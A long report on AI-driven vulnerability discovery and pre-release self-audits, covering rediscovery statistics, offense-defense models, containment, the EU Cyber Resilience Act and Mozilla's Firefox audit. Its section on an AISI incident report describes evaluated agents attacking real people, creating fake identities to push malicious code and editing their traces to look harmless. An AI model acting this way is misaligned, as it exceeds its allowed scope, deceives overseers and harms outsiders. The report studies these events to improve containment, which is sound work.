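A software owner can fix hundreds of flaws without hindering an attacker who knows about different ones. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017), a study by the US think tank RAND, measured how often others discover the same flaws, using zero-days from 2002 to 2016. CyberScoop reported that others had discovered about 5.7% of a given stockpile after one year and 40% after 14 years.

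If an attacker holds 100 zero-days, about 94 will still be secret after a year. If others kept finding 5.7% of the remainder each year, 75 would be left after five years and 44 after fourteen. RAND's 14-year figure implies that 60 would be left, so the rate of discovery must have slowed, perhaps because the easy flaws were found first. An attacker with three interchangeable zero-days, each with a 5.7% chance of discovery within a year, would have a 99.98% chance of having at least one left at the end of that year.

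The true overlap may be higher, because Ablon's collision rate counts only flaws that someone else independently found and disclosed, not those that rivals found and kept secret. Some people in the trade also disputed RAND's findings, which put the average life of a zero-day at 6.9 years. Brown of Exodus, a company that had supplied a Firefox zero-day to a law enforcement customer, put it closer to one year in Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*.

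In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) examined more than 2,600 vulnerabilities and measured how often two different parties had reported the same one. The rate was 12.7% overall, 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first disclosure. Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, went unnoticed for about two years before two teams found it within days of each other.

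Such clustering suggests that researchers often follow the same leads. It doesn't show that attackers do too, since people who exploit flaws may look in different places from people who report them. Once a flaw is fixed, no one else can report it, which lowers the count. Herr and colleagues also counted Google's automatic testing system as a possible finder, so these are not purely human discoveries.

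The overlap between the bugs attackers find and those defenders find probably falls as software matures. Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* reports a market model in which the two sides shared 9% of the bugs in young software and 0.8% in mature software. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street*, which describes research with economists from MIT and Harvard, concludes that paying for better discovery tools would drain attackers' stockpiles more efficiently than bounties alone.

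If both sides run the same model, the overlap could be far higher than any of these figures. A1's results allow a rough estimate, though Gervais and Zhou don't make one themselves. o3-pro solved 18 incidents in its first run and 23 across both runs. If the second run also solved about 18, the two runs had about 13 in common, or 72% of what each found. The same calculation gives 88% for o3 and 50% for Gemini Pro. Each contract in this test had one known flaw, so two runs on a program with thousands of flaws could easily diverge more. Still, 72% is far above 5.7%, and a defender who finds most of what an attacker would find is in a much stronger position than RAND's figures suggest.

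### What happens as both sides search harder?

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, argue that growing investment in bug-finding first favours attackers and later defenders. In their simplest model, a system has N flaws and nobody adds any. The attacker's effort is enough to find A of them and the defender's enough to find D, both at random and independently. The attacker can use whatever the defender has missed, so the expected number of usable zero-days is

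E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

With 10 flaws and equal effort, the results are as follows.

| Flaws each side finds | Zero-days the attacker can use, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0 |

When both sides find only a few flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so the attacker can use nearly everything it finds. As the defender gets closer to finding every flaw, fewer are left for the attacker to exploit. The number of usable flaws peaks when the defender has found half of all flaws. This is still true if the defender always finds twice as many as the attacker, although the peak is then only 1.25 usable flaws.

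Where the two sides are on this curve depends on the software. If they find flaws independently, the share of an attacker's flaws that defenders also find equals the share of all flaws that defenders have found. RAND's 5.7% would then put defenders far short of halfway, where more searching by both sides helps attackers. The OpenBSD estimate of 67.6% would put them past halfway. But OpenBSD is unusually well audited, and Ozment and Schechter's model extrapolates from what people could find with the tools of the time. A stronger tool that reveals many more flaws increases N and can put even OpenBSD's developers below half.

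Garfinkel and Dafoe foresaw that highly optimised tools might lead both sides to the same flaws, which would favour the defender. With an overlap of 72%, an attacker who found five flaws would have 1.4 left to use, compared with 2.5 in the table. An attacker who found one would have 0.28, compared with 0.9. High overlap therefore helps defenders most at the beginning, when they fare worst in the basic model. Garfinkel and Dafoe call the short-term effect of automation ambiguous for this reason. They think defenders would clearly benefit in the long run if tools could find a large majority of flaws faster than programmers add new ones.

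Reaching that majority may be very expensive. The basic model assumes that each unit of effort finds as many flaws as the last. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, tested this assumption for fuzzers, tools that feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs to make it fail. They ran two popular fuzzers on nearly 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. From the timings, they calculated that twice as many machines would find the same bugs in half the time, but that each additional bug within a fixed time would take exponentially more machines. If every new bug requires a doubling, ten more bugs require 1,024 times as many machines.

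Böhme and Falk give a hypothetical example. Google's fuzzers, running on 25,000 machines, have stopped finding bugs, so Google uses 2.5 million machines for a month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker with the same fuzzer would then need 250 million machines to find five more in a month. An attacker with 5 million should find about 0.75 new bugs on average if the number of machines needed keeps rising at the same rate, though Böhme and Falk put the chance of finding even one at about 15% or less.

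Each additional flaw takes exponentially more computing power to find, which makes finding every flaw nearly impossible but also protects an owner who searches first. An attacker with the same tool and a similar budget will mostly rediscover flaws that the owner has already fixed. This law describes fuzzers, and it may not hold for language models, which read code and reason about it. A better model may also easily find a flaw that the old one would have missed however many machines ran it.

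### New code and late fixes

Garfinkel and Dafoe's basic model leaves out new flaws. Suppose programmers add 20 flaws to a program each year and the owner removes 10% of the total. The total settles at 200, because 10% of 200 is the 20 flaws added each year. If better tools raise the removal rate to 20%, the total falls towards 100. But if AI also helps the programmers write twice as much code with the same density of flaws, they add 40 flaws a year and the total returns to 200.

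In OpenBSD, 53 of the 140 reported flaws were in code that developers added or changed during the study. The version released after the starting point had 33 reported flaws per million new lines, compared with 8.6 in the original code, possibly because it included new encryption software that attracted bug hunters. Shi, Zou and colleagues found that today's developers don't necessarily write more secure code. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) cites tests in which leading AI models of the time frequently wrote vulnerable code.

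Attackers can also add flaws on purpose. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) cites research on hiding new vulnerabilities in patches offered to overworked maintainers. The attack cost about a thousandth as much as the defence, and automated defences detected only around 62% of attempts. An owner who scans every change before release can let in fewer accidental and planted flaws, though the 62% figure suggests some planted ones will still get through.

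For software already in use, publishing a fix can help attackers, because it reveals the flaw to everyone and many users patch slowly. Rescorla worked out when disclosure still reduces the cost of break-ins. Let p be the chance that an attacker would otherwise rediscover the flaw, C_private the cost of break-ins while only a few attackers know about it, and C_public the cost after publication. Disclosure pays only if

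p × (C_private + C_public) > C_public

If secret attacks would cost $1 million and public ones $4 million, disclosure is worthwhile only if p, the chance that someone else finds the flaw, exceeds 80%. RAND's figure of 40% after 14 years is far too low. The rough overlap figures for two runs of the same AI model, 72% and 88%, fall on either side of 80%, so widespread use of exploit generators could make disclosure worthwhile where Rescorla thought it harmful. He assumed that nobody was already exploiting the flaw, and he allowed that research on automatic discovery might be worthwhile. A self-audit before release avoids the problem because no users have the flawed version yet.

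*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022), a CSET paper, models the contest between patching and exploitation and finds that better vulnerability discovery could help attackers more than defenders. According to CSET's summary, if AI could write both exploits and patches instantly, 30% more systems would be exposed after 100 days than without those technologies. Someone would still have to install the patches, and doing that five times faster would cut the peak number of exposed vulnerabilities by about 25%. CSET also gives a "400 percent" decrease in exposed computers after 100 days, which is impossible and presumably means a four- or fivefold reduction.

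*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) treats each flaw as having a growing population of attackers until someone finds and patches it. In one version of the model, exploitation stays limited only if the attackers' growth rate is lower than both the discovery rate and the effective patching rate. Suppose the attackers using a flaw grow by 10% a day while defenders close 5% of the open flaws each day. Few flaws stay open long, but attackers multiply on those faster than the flaws disappear, so the expected number of attacks has no upper limit. In the paper's numerical example, AI speeds up patching but leaves discovery as the bottleneck, and exploitation goes from limited to unlimited. Defenders can therefore lose ground even as their patching improves, if attackers speed up more than discovery does.

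### One hole or one link?

People on both sides of this debate repeat the slogan that an attacker needs only one hole, while a defender has to close them all. Rescorla traces a version of this to Anderson, who argued that a large number of hard-to-find flaws favours the attacker because finding one is easier than finding them all. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which concerns organisations that lag in security, uses the same reasoning to explain why low investment favours attackers.

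The opposing slogan is that a defender needs to break only one link in a chain. PentesterLab (2026), a company that sells security training, points out that a modern exploit often combines several flaws. One may give the attacker control of a browser process, another a way out of the sandbox that isolates it, and a third control of the operating system. Removing any one of these flaws breaks the chain. The defender can also rewrite weak code without first proving that it is exploitable.

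Both slogans fit what the Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) calls an "OR-of-ANDs" structure. An attacker succeeds if any path works, but a path works only if all its links do. The table illustrates this with 100 independent paths.

| Links in each path | Chance of a break-in if each link has a 10% chance of being open | Chance if each link has a 5% chance of being open |
|---|---|---|
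| 1 | 99.997% | 99.4% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 1.2% |

Halving the number of weaknesses makes almost no difference when an attacker needs only one, but it cuts the risk by a factor of nearly eight when an attack needs three. The argument that attackers need only one hole is right about the café's voucher and many smart contracts, where a single error is enough to lose the money. The argument that defenders need to break only one link is better suited to browsers and phones with several layers of protection.

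Breaking a link helps only if the attacker has no replacement for it. An attacker with three ways out of the sandbox can lose two and still have a working chain, and RAND's figures suggest that human defenders would rarely have found all three. Real paths also share links, which the table doesn't include. If every path runs through the same sandbox, strengthening it blocks them all, but a flaw there makes every path easier to exploit.

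PentesterLab adds that teams selling exploits can't send secret work to an outside company's model, so they have to use weaker open-weight models on their own computers. Software owners can use the best tools on their own code. This gives owners an advantage over secretive professional teams, but a criminal who is less worried about secrecy may use a commercial model anyway.

### What do people expect now?

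In many recent forecasts, attackers gain first and defenders may catch up later. Guo and colleagues argued in 2025 that AI would probably benefit attackers more in the short term, but that defenders could eventually benefit more if they coordinated testing, defensive tools and secure design. They found no demonstrated effect of AI on developing and deploying fixes, while AI-assisted phishing and other attacks on people were already happening on a large scale. Their review covered models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, so its account of repair is out of date. The AI Cyber Challenge has since shown that AI systems can write working patches, although installing them is a separate task.

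*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* also allows that AI may restore the balance in the long run. Its more immediate concern is that models can write plausible but false vulnerability reports in seconds, while experts need hours or days to review them. Attackers can also target defensive agents, for instance by hiding instructions in the material the agents read. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes no firm prediction and warns that defensive tools may shift the balance in unpredictable ways.

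Aspen Digital is more hopeful. Its researchers looked for reductions in threats, vulnerabilities and the consequences of attacks, and concluded that defenders may finally be gaining momentum, especially in software security. Their evidence covers the whole field, so it can't separate the effect of AI bug-finding from other improvements.

IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* predicts a "discovery boom" as models uncover flaws that have built up over many years, and warns of systemic risk if repair can't keep pace. Hospitals and public utilities are especially exposed because patching disrupts their work. *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* describes how AI agents could continuously scan and repair software across networks, but predicts that attackers will concentrate on old programs whose flaws defenders can find but can't reliably patch.

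## How can a project owner test its own code before release?

A company that tests its own unreleased software has the source code, the design documents, a realistic test copy and time to work before anyone can attack. It can also change the code or postpone the release. An outside attacker usually has none of these advantages.

The design documents matter because a program can run exactly as written and still do something its owner never wanted. The café's code may not show whether two free coffees from one voucher are a mistake or a promotion. Google Cloud points out that source code rarely contains this kind of business intent. Anthropic recommends connecting security agents to the places where a company keeps this knowledge, such as chat threads and earlier reviews. But Google Cloud warns that corporate documents are often stale or contradictory, so an agent may judge the code by a rule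 that the company dropped years ago.

| Advantage | Closed code before release | Open-source code before release | Code already in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | Owner only | Everyone | Owner only if closed, but customers may hold the compiled program |
| Design documents | Owner only | Largely public | Same as before release |
| Realistic test copy | Owner only | Anyone can build one | Owner's copy is usually closest to the live system |
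| Time before exposure | Until release | Little, if development is public | None |
| Power to change the code | Full | Full over the official version | Helps only users who install the change |
| Power to delay release | Full | Full over the official version | None |

Open-source maintainers lose most of the head start because many of them develop in public, where an outsider can scan a change as soon as a programmer proposes it. In *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI*, Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson (2026) warn researchers that others, including attackers, are quite likely looking at the same code at any given moment. Maintainers still decide what goes into the official version and when it comes out.

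Keeping the source closed also helps less once customers have the program on their own machines. Aniszczyk and colleagues consider current public models very effective at scanning compiled programs as well as source code. Code that runs only on the owner's servers stays better hidden. The risk is greatest for smart contracts, because their owners generally can't change the code after deploying it.

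### Deciding what to test

In October, OpenSSF (2026), a foundation for open-source software security, published a free guide to finding and fixing vulnerabilities with AI. It covers preparation, then a repeated cycle of finding, checking, ranking and repairing flaws. In a 2026 talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair, Anthropic staff described much the same sequence and said that teams tend to arrive at it by themselves.

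Suppose the café chain is preparing a new version of its app that will let customers load money onto it and send part of their balance to a friend as a gift. The chain's programmers begin with a threat model, a short description of what they want to protect and from whom. Aniszczyk and colleagues reduce this to four questions: What is the software? How could someone break it? How will its makers prevent that? Did their measures work?

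The programmers decide that the balances matter most, followed by customers' purchase histories and the ability to sell coffee during the morning rush. They also write down what they will ignore, such as flaws that require full control of the chain's server, because someone with that control gains nothing new from them. Aniszczyk and colleagues recommend stating these exclusions because tools often report "amazing" findings that only work under conditions the owner has already ruled out.

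Next, the chain has to work out what it is allowed to test. A payment company processes the cards, a cloud company runs the servers, franchisees own some of the tills, and the app contains dozens of open-source libraries. The chain can test its own copies of the libraries on its own machines, but any flaw it finds also affects other people's software, so it should report it privately to the maintainers. Attacking the payment company's live service without permission, even as a test, would be a crime in many countries.

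The chain therefore checks the cloud company's rules on security testing, leaves out the franchisees' tills and replaces the payment service with a simple imitation. CSET notes that some flaws in business logic appear only when an application interacts with other systems. The test could miss such flaws if the imitation behaves differently from the real service. To test the connection to the real service properly, the chain would need the payment company's agreement.

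### Keeping the test contained

An exploit generator has to carry out attacks to test whether they work. OpenSSF advises running it in a sandbox (an isolated environment), with human approval for risky actions and a switch that stops everything.

*PoCo* (Andersson, Hobbelhagen and colleagues, 2026) presents one such arrangement for an agent that writes proofs of concept for smart contract flaws a human auditor has already described. The agent runs code in isolated containers, away from the host computer's passwords and keys. It may use only commands on an approved list, and none of them can send a transaction to a real blockchain, so it has no command for spending anyone's money even if it misunderstands its task.

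The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, learned in July 2026 what can happen without such limits. In the evaluation, agents had to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, partly so that the agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous behaviour.

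In 10 of the runs, agents acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent submitted malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press for approval. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

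Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from a single run, so the other nine runs must have used Mythos 5. That is about one in five of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, but the rate would be a poor estimate for other settings because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort, and one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

AISI's virtual machines isolated the agents from its other systems. No agent escaped the sandbox or tried to attack those systems. The isolation protected AISI but not the people the agents could reach over the internet. An owner who thinks of a sandbox only as protection for its own network could make the same mistake of leaving outsiders exposed.

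AISI gives several reasons for the agents' behaviour. The challenge was hard, and in some runs a faulty task description led the agent to believe that it had no solution within the rules. But agents also went out of bounds in runs with correct instructions. AISI had not told them to leave real people alone, because it was unclear whether models with alignment training needed to be told. Such an instruction may not have been enough. In a later replay of the scenario, which AISI reported in October, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks.

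A self-audit can put an agent under similar pressure. If the café's code is sound, the agent can't find a way to steal money from it. The chain should therefore accept "nothing found" as a valid result and limit the agent's time and spending, so that the agent doesn't keep searching for ever stranger routes.

The agents were active from 25 to 28 July. On the morning of the 28th, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped all the runs within an hour. The team relied on general network monitoring because AISI had no monitoring built to watch the evaluation as it ran. AISI is now adding such monitoring and finer controls on network access, and says its evaluators will have to justify internet access each time.

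AISI stresses that the public can't get these models in the configuration it tested, but some project owners may come close. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's invitation-only programme for defenders, get Mythos 5 without the classifiers that protect its public counterpart, Fable 5. A member that also gave the model open internet access would recreate much of AISI's set-up.

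The café chain uses an outside company's model, so it blocks every connection from its test machine except the one to that company. The programmers download the tools they need beforehand, fill the test copy with invented customer records and remove every live password. One of them watches the agent and can stop it.

### From suspicions to proven flaws

OpenSSF advises owners to start simply, because a short request to a reasonably good model, with a hint about where to look, can work surprisingly well. But one run will probably miss flaws that later runs would find, so the café chain runs its agent twice and adds the reports from an older scanner. This gives it 60 reports, or 35 after it merges duplicates.

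Aniszczyk and colleagues estimate that a developer needs one to eight hours to evaluate a vulnerability report. Thirty-five reports would therefore take 35 to 280 hours, or up to seven weeks of one person's time. To reduce this work, the chain has a second agent try to prove each suspicion before a person reads it. OpenSSF recommends keeping this step separate from the search because an agent that does both often dismisses real vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* (2026) describes a commercial scanner that also uses a separate stage to examine each finding and give it a confidence rating.

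A proof can run without errors and still fail to demonstrate the flaw. Andersson and colleagues tested PoCo with three language models on 23 real vulnerabilities. It produced proofs that ran in 50 cases, but only 32 were correct. An incorrect proof might, for instance, reach the faulty function without creating the conditions that make it fail. The researchers identified the correct proofs by using repairs that the contracts' developers had written. An owner who has just found a flaw and has no repair yet can't use this check.

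The café chain can instead check whether customers get out more value than they put in. In one proof, Anna loads €20 and sends it to Ben as a gift. Ben spends it on coffee, Anna cancels the gift, and the app refunds her €20. Customers put in €20 and got out €40 in coffee and refunds, which should be impossible regardless of the agent's account of what it did.

The second agent proves eight flaws. The first run found six of them and the second run also found six, with four found by both. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from the overlap between two catches, and the same method gives a rough estimate of how many flaws are left. The second run found four of the first run's six flaws, or two-thirds. If it also found two-thirds of all the flaws, there are about nine in total, so perhaps one remains. If the two runs had shared only two flaws, they would have found ten between them,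 and the estimated total would be 18.

The estimate is usually too low because both runs tend to find the easy flaws. It also leaves out any flaw the tool can't find at all. OpenSSF's stopping rule partly allows for this by having owners continue until repeated runs, using several approaches, no longer turn up anything useful.

The 27 unproven suspicions may still be real flaws, so a programmer reads the ones that affect balances. The chain also ranks the eight proven flaws by severity, but Aniszczyk and colleagues say models tend to exaggerate severity, and that no outsider can rate a project's risk without knowing how the owner uses the software and what other protections are in place. The programmers decide that three of the flaws could cost customers money or expose their purchases, and that four are minor. The last is in an open-source library that the app uses to add photos to gifts.

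### Repairing and deciding on release

An agent's first repair for the gift flaw blocks cancellation once the friend has spent the whole gift. The original proof no longer works, but if Ben spends €19 and leaves €1, Anna can still cancel and get back €20. A second attempt removes cancellation, which fixes the flaw but takes away a feature the chain has promised its customers. The correct repair refunds only what Ben has not spent.

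Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, researchers at the password company 1Password, found both kinds of failure when they asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six complex, high-impact vulnerabilities under varying conditions (*Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*). According to the OpenSSF guide, *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* (Wheeler, 2026), only 26.0% of the patches fully removed the vulnerability without materially changing what the program did. Another 53.9% left the vulnerability in place, added a new one or did both. The remaining 20% or so presumably removed the vulnerability but materially changed the program's behaviour.

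A later review, which Wheeler also cites, found that some of the study's instructions had told the models to apply the wrong fix or had forbidden testing. The reviewers found that 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the exploit supplied with the task. They acknowledge that this is far too generous as a measure of repair, and the gap between 86% and 26% shows why. An owner who only reran the supplied exploit would have accepted most of these patches, including many bad ones.

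PatchBench, a 2026 test that Wheeler describes, covers a wider variety of flaws in C and C++ programs. It guards against memorised fixes and checks that each patch removes the flaw itself, not just one example of it. The best agent solved 59% of the 213 tasks, and 67 were not solved by any agent. Repair scores in CyberGym-E2E were well above 80%, probably in part because its patch check was looser, though the tasks also differed.

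OpenSSF tells owners never to merge an AI-written patch without automated tests and human review. Even with these checks, AI saves time on simple flaws. It may not on complex ones, because Mierczuk and colleagues argue that a reviewer often needs as much understanding to judge a patch as to write a good one. Reviewers should also check any new library that a patch adds. Aniszczyk and colleagues warn that models sometimes recommend libraries that don't exist, and that attackers register the invented names and publish malicious code under them.

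The café's programmers keep the original proof as a regression test. It runs automatically whenever someone changes the code and fails if the flaw returns. They also add two more tests. In the first, Ben spends only part of the gift. In the second, he spends nothing and Anna is entitled to her full refund. This second test would have caught the patch that removed cancellation. OpenSSF suggests turning repaired flaws into rules for code scanners, which might find the same mistake elsewhere in the program.

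The chain must now decide whether to release the app. It has repaired the three serious flaws and two of the minor ones. A named manager accepts the other two minor flaws in writing, with a date for fixing them. The maintainers of the photo library need three more weeks, so the chain switches off photos and releases the rest of the app. If the flaw were in the gift function, the chain could hold back gifts or the whole version. The choice would be much harder for an owner whose customers already depend on the feature.

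### When to test again

If a project audits its code only once, before release, its programmers have months of changes to examine at once. OpenSSF advises evaluating every proposed change before it enters the code. Scanning a single change takes little compute, and the programmer who wrote it still remembers it. But two changes that each look harmless can cause a flaw together. If one programmer adds gifts in March and another adds refunds in May, neither change alone contains the café's flaw. A full audit before release can catch such flaws because it tests the assembled program.

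The chain also needs to repeat the full audit after release, even if nobody has touched the code, because the underlying libraries and the available tools change. CyberGym scores rose so steeply between 2025 and 2026 that a clean audit from 2025 is weak evidence of what an attacker could find a year later. A new generation of models is a better reason to scan again than a fixed date, although a regular schedule is easier to keep. Anthropic added scheduled scans to Claude Security after customers said they wanted continuous coverage rather than one-off audits.

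### Keeping the findings secret

The café chain's audit produces a list of eight flaws with a working demonstration of each. Anyone who stole the list could exploit those flaws without an exploit generator. Aniszczyk and colleagues say that proofs of concept are equally useful to attackers, and advise keeping them private until a fix is available.

Copies of exploits and findings spread easily. The agent's log contains every attempt, failed or successful. PoCo, for example, records complete transcripts, which help researchers understand its mistakes but also preserve its exploits. Claude Security can export findings as files or send them to chat and task-tracking tools such as Slack and Jira. This gets repairs to the right programmer faster, but anyone who breaks into the chat system can also read the findings.

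Dismissed reports should also be kept confidential. Claude Security lets users record why they dismissed a finding, so that later reviewers don't repeat the work. If they dismissed it by mistake, the record describes a real flaw that nobody plans to fix.

The AI company may hold another copy. Aniszczyk and colleagues warn that public models run on shared infrastructure, where a skilled attacker might extract other users' data, and that some providers train on customers' requests. An owner can avoid both risks by running an open-weight model on its own machines, but may have to give up the most advanced features. For the café chain, a weaker audit is probably the greater danger. A company that makes software for hospitals or banks might decide differently, or use a local model for the most sensitive parts.

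The chain gives four people access to the full findings and tells other programmers only about the flaw they have to repair. It lists the task in its tracker as "correct gift refunds" and keeps the proof in a restricted folder. After each run, the programmers wipe the test machine so that the next agent starts without the previous one's exploits.

Regression tests in open-source projects can help attackers, because a good test repeats much of the original exploit and anyone can read it. Maintainers can publish the fix first and add the test after users have had time to update. The fix still shows attackers where to look, but the test would also show them how to exploit the flaw.

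### What does EU law require?

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for hardware and software sold in the EU. It covers products from baby monitors to apps, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). The legal definition of a product also includes its remote data processing, so the café's app and the server behind it would probably both count.

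The reporting rules took effect on 11 September 2026. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product, and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure becomes available. For severe security incidents, the first two deadlines are the same, but the final report is due within a month. *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, adds that organisations supporting open-source projects must also report, to the extent that they take part in development.

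A flaw that an owner finds in its own audit doesn't normally fall under these rules. *CRA Reporting* (Brombach, 2026) quotes the legal definition, which requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the vulnerability without the system owner's permission. When the café's programmers exploit their own test copy, there is no malicious actor and the owner has agreed, so proving eight flaws in an afternoon doesn't start the 24-hour reporting deadline.

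The notification goes to a national response team and to ENISA through a platform that went live in September (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*). It is not a public report, although Brombach describes it as one. The platform creates the same custody problem on a larger scale, because many manufacturers will have no fix after 24 hours and it will hold information on flaws that are still open. ENISA says security measures protect confidentiality, and in exceptional cases the first response team may delay passing a report to teams in other countries.

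When the Act applies in full from December 2027, Annex I will require manufacturers to put products on the EU market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities", where their risk assessment makes this applicable. Taken alone, the word "known" seems to favour companies that don't look for flaws. A company that audits its app and confirms eight flaws would have to deal with them before selling it, while a competitor that never looked could release at once.

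The rest of the Act makes that strategy risky. Annex I also requires manufacturers to make their products secure enough for the risks involved, and to test and review that security regularly. A company that had avoided looking for flaws would struggle to show that it had met either requirement. It also couldn't expect to stay ignorant for long, since customers, bounty hunters and thieves can run the same tools on the released product. If a thief finds a flaw first, the company will have to report it within 24 hours and write a fix while the attack continues.

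On balance, the Act encourages owners to look for flaws before release. Its effect on whether they look for attacks is less clear, because the 24-hour deadline for reporting exploitation starts when the manufacturer becomes aware of it. A company that examines its logs carefully will therefore have more to report than one that rarely checks them. It is too early to know whether any companies have responded by checking their logs less.

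Open-source projects may face the pressure indirectly. Manufacturers build on libraries whose volunteer maintainers can't always fix flaws as fast as manufacturers need. Aniszczyk and colleagues expect some companies to respond by patching their own copies of a library. This would protect their products sooner, but each company would have to maintain its copy alone, and other users might no longer know which version contains the security fixes.

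## What have self-audits found, and what do they miss?

The café chain can keep its audit results private, and most companies probably do the same. Published counts of AI-found flaws therefore skew towards open-source projects, where outsiders scan other people's code and report their findings publicly. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that some partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, such as Microsoft and Cisco, quietly patch flaws in their own software, which never appear in Anthropic's public record. That record covers outside scanning, including thousands of reports to open-source maintainers, while evidence about self-audits is limited to what software owners choose to publish.

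### Mozilla's audit of Firefox

Mozilla has published one of the fullest accounts of a self-audit. It first scanned its Firefox browser with Claude Opus 4.6. That scan led to fixes for 22 security bugs in Firefox 148, according to Mozilla's announcement, quoted in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026). Mozilla then got early access to Claude Mythos Preview. Firefox 150, released in April 2026, fixed 271 flaws that Mozilla found with the new model.

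Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) rates 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. A high rating means that ordinary behaviour, such as visiting a web page, can trigger the flaw. A moderate flaw is just as serious but requires unusual and complicated steps from the victim. A low-severity flaw is an annoyance, such as a crash that does no further harm.

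Mozilla's earlier AI audits used models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, which only read the code and raised too many false alarms to be useful on a large scale. The newer agents could write and run a test for each suspected bug. Mozilla built its system on its existing fuzzing infrastructure and ran many agents in parallel, each searching one file on a temporary virtual machine. The rest of the system removed duplicates, tracked the reports and helped people triage them. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

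In April, Mozilla shipped fixes for 423 security bugs, more than in a whole year at its typical 2025 rate of 20 to 30 a month. Outsiders had reported 41 of them, and Mozilla's own staff and tools had found the other 382, or 90% of the total. Those 382 consist of the 271 in Firefox 150 and another 111, roughly a third of which came from older techniques such as fuzzing. The 90% covers only flaws that Mozilla fixed, so it doesn't show how many flaws attackers know about that Mozilla hasn't found.

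Mozilla attributes the roughly twelvefold rise, from 22 flaws to 271, to both better models and better ways of using them. It built its own search system between the two counts, and the published figures can't show how much of the increase came from each.

Schneier's title correctly calls the 271 flaws zero-days, but they aren't 271 working attacks. Mozilla generally doesn't build exploits. If a sanitizer reports a dangerous kind of memory error, Mozilla assumes that someone could exploit it with enough effort and gives it a high rating. This leaves more time for finding and fixing bugs, and it avoids dismissing a real danger just because nobody managed to exploit it quickly. An owner with fewer programmers might not be able to be this cautious, because every suspicious crash joins the repair queue.

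Attackers would also have to combine many of the flaws with others. Firefox runs the content of web pages in a sandbox, and several of the bugs that Mozilla made public let an attacker escape from it. To search for these, the agents could alter the part of Firefox inside the sandbox, as if an attacker had already taken it over. A real attacker would need another flaw to take over that part, so fixing an escape bug removes one of the flaws the attack depends on.

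The agents' failed attacks also showed that an earlier defence worked. Outside researchers had previously escaped the sandbox by tampering with prototypes, the templates from which JavaScript objects inherit their behaviour. Mozilla responded by locking the templates by default, which was more thorough than fixing each escape separately. It later found many attempts to use this route in the agents' logs, and the lock had stopped them. An owner who keeps such logs can check whether a scan tried an attack and failed or never tried it.

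Many of these flaws were already in versions of Firefox that people were using when the audit found them. One of the published bugs was 15 years old and another was 20, and anyone could have read the code during that time. Mozilla says it hasn't yet found all of Firefox's hidden flaws. It plans to scan each change as programmers add it, which would catch new flaws before release.

### What other owners report

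The largest count comes from a survey of Glasswing partners. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports Anthropic's figure of at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. More than 33,000 had been rated critical or high by October, although that number may include some of the 5,500 flaws Anthropic verified separately in open-source software.

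Only some of the partners answered, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. Five times the reported total would be about 645,000 flaws. That estimate depends heavily on the partners that didn't answer, which may have found just as much and kept it secret, or may have had little to report. Partners may also differ in what they count as verified or as one flaw.

Fewer than half of the partners that answered said how many flaws they had patched, so the survey is much better evidence of discovery than of protection. Two days after publishing it, Anthropic (2026) said the partners had found many vulnerabilities but acknowledged that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk."

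The partners' severity ratings aren't directly comparable with Firefox's. About two-thirds of Mozilla's 271 flaws were high severity, while about a quarter of the flaws the partners found were high or critical. Mozilla assumes that memory errors are exploitable, which would account for some of the difference. The partners also scanned many kinds of software, and some of the flaws they found had no rating yet.

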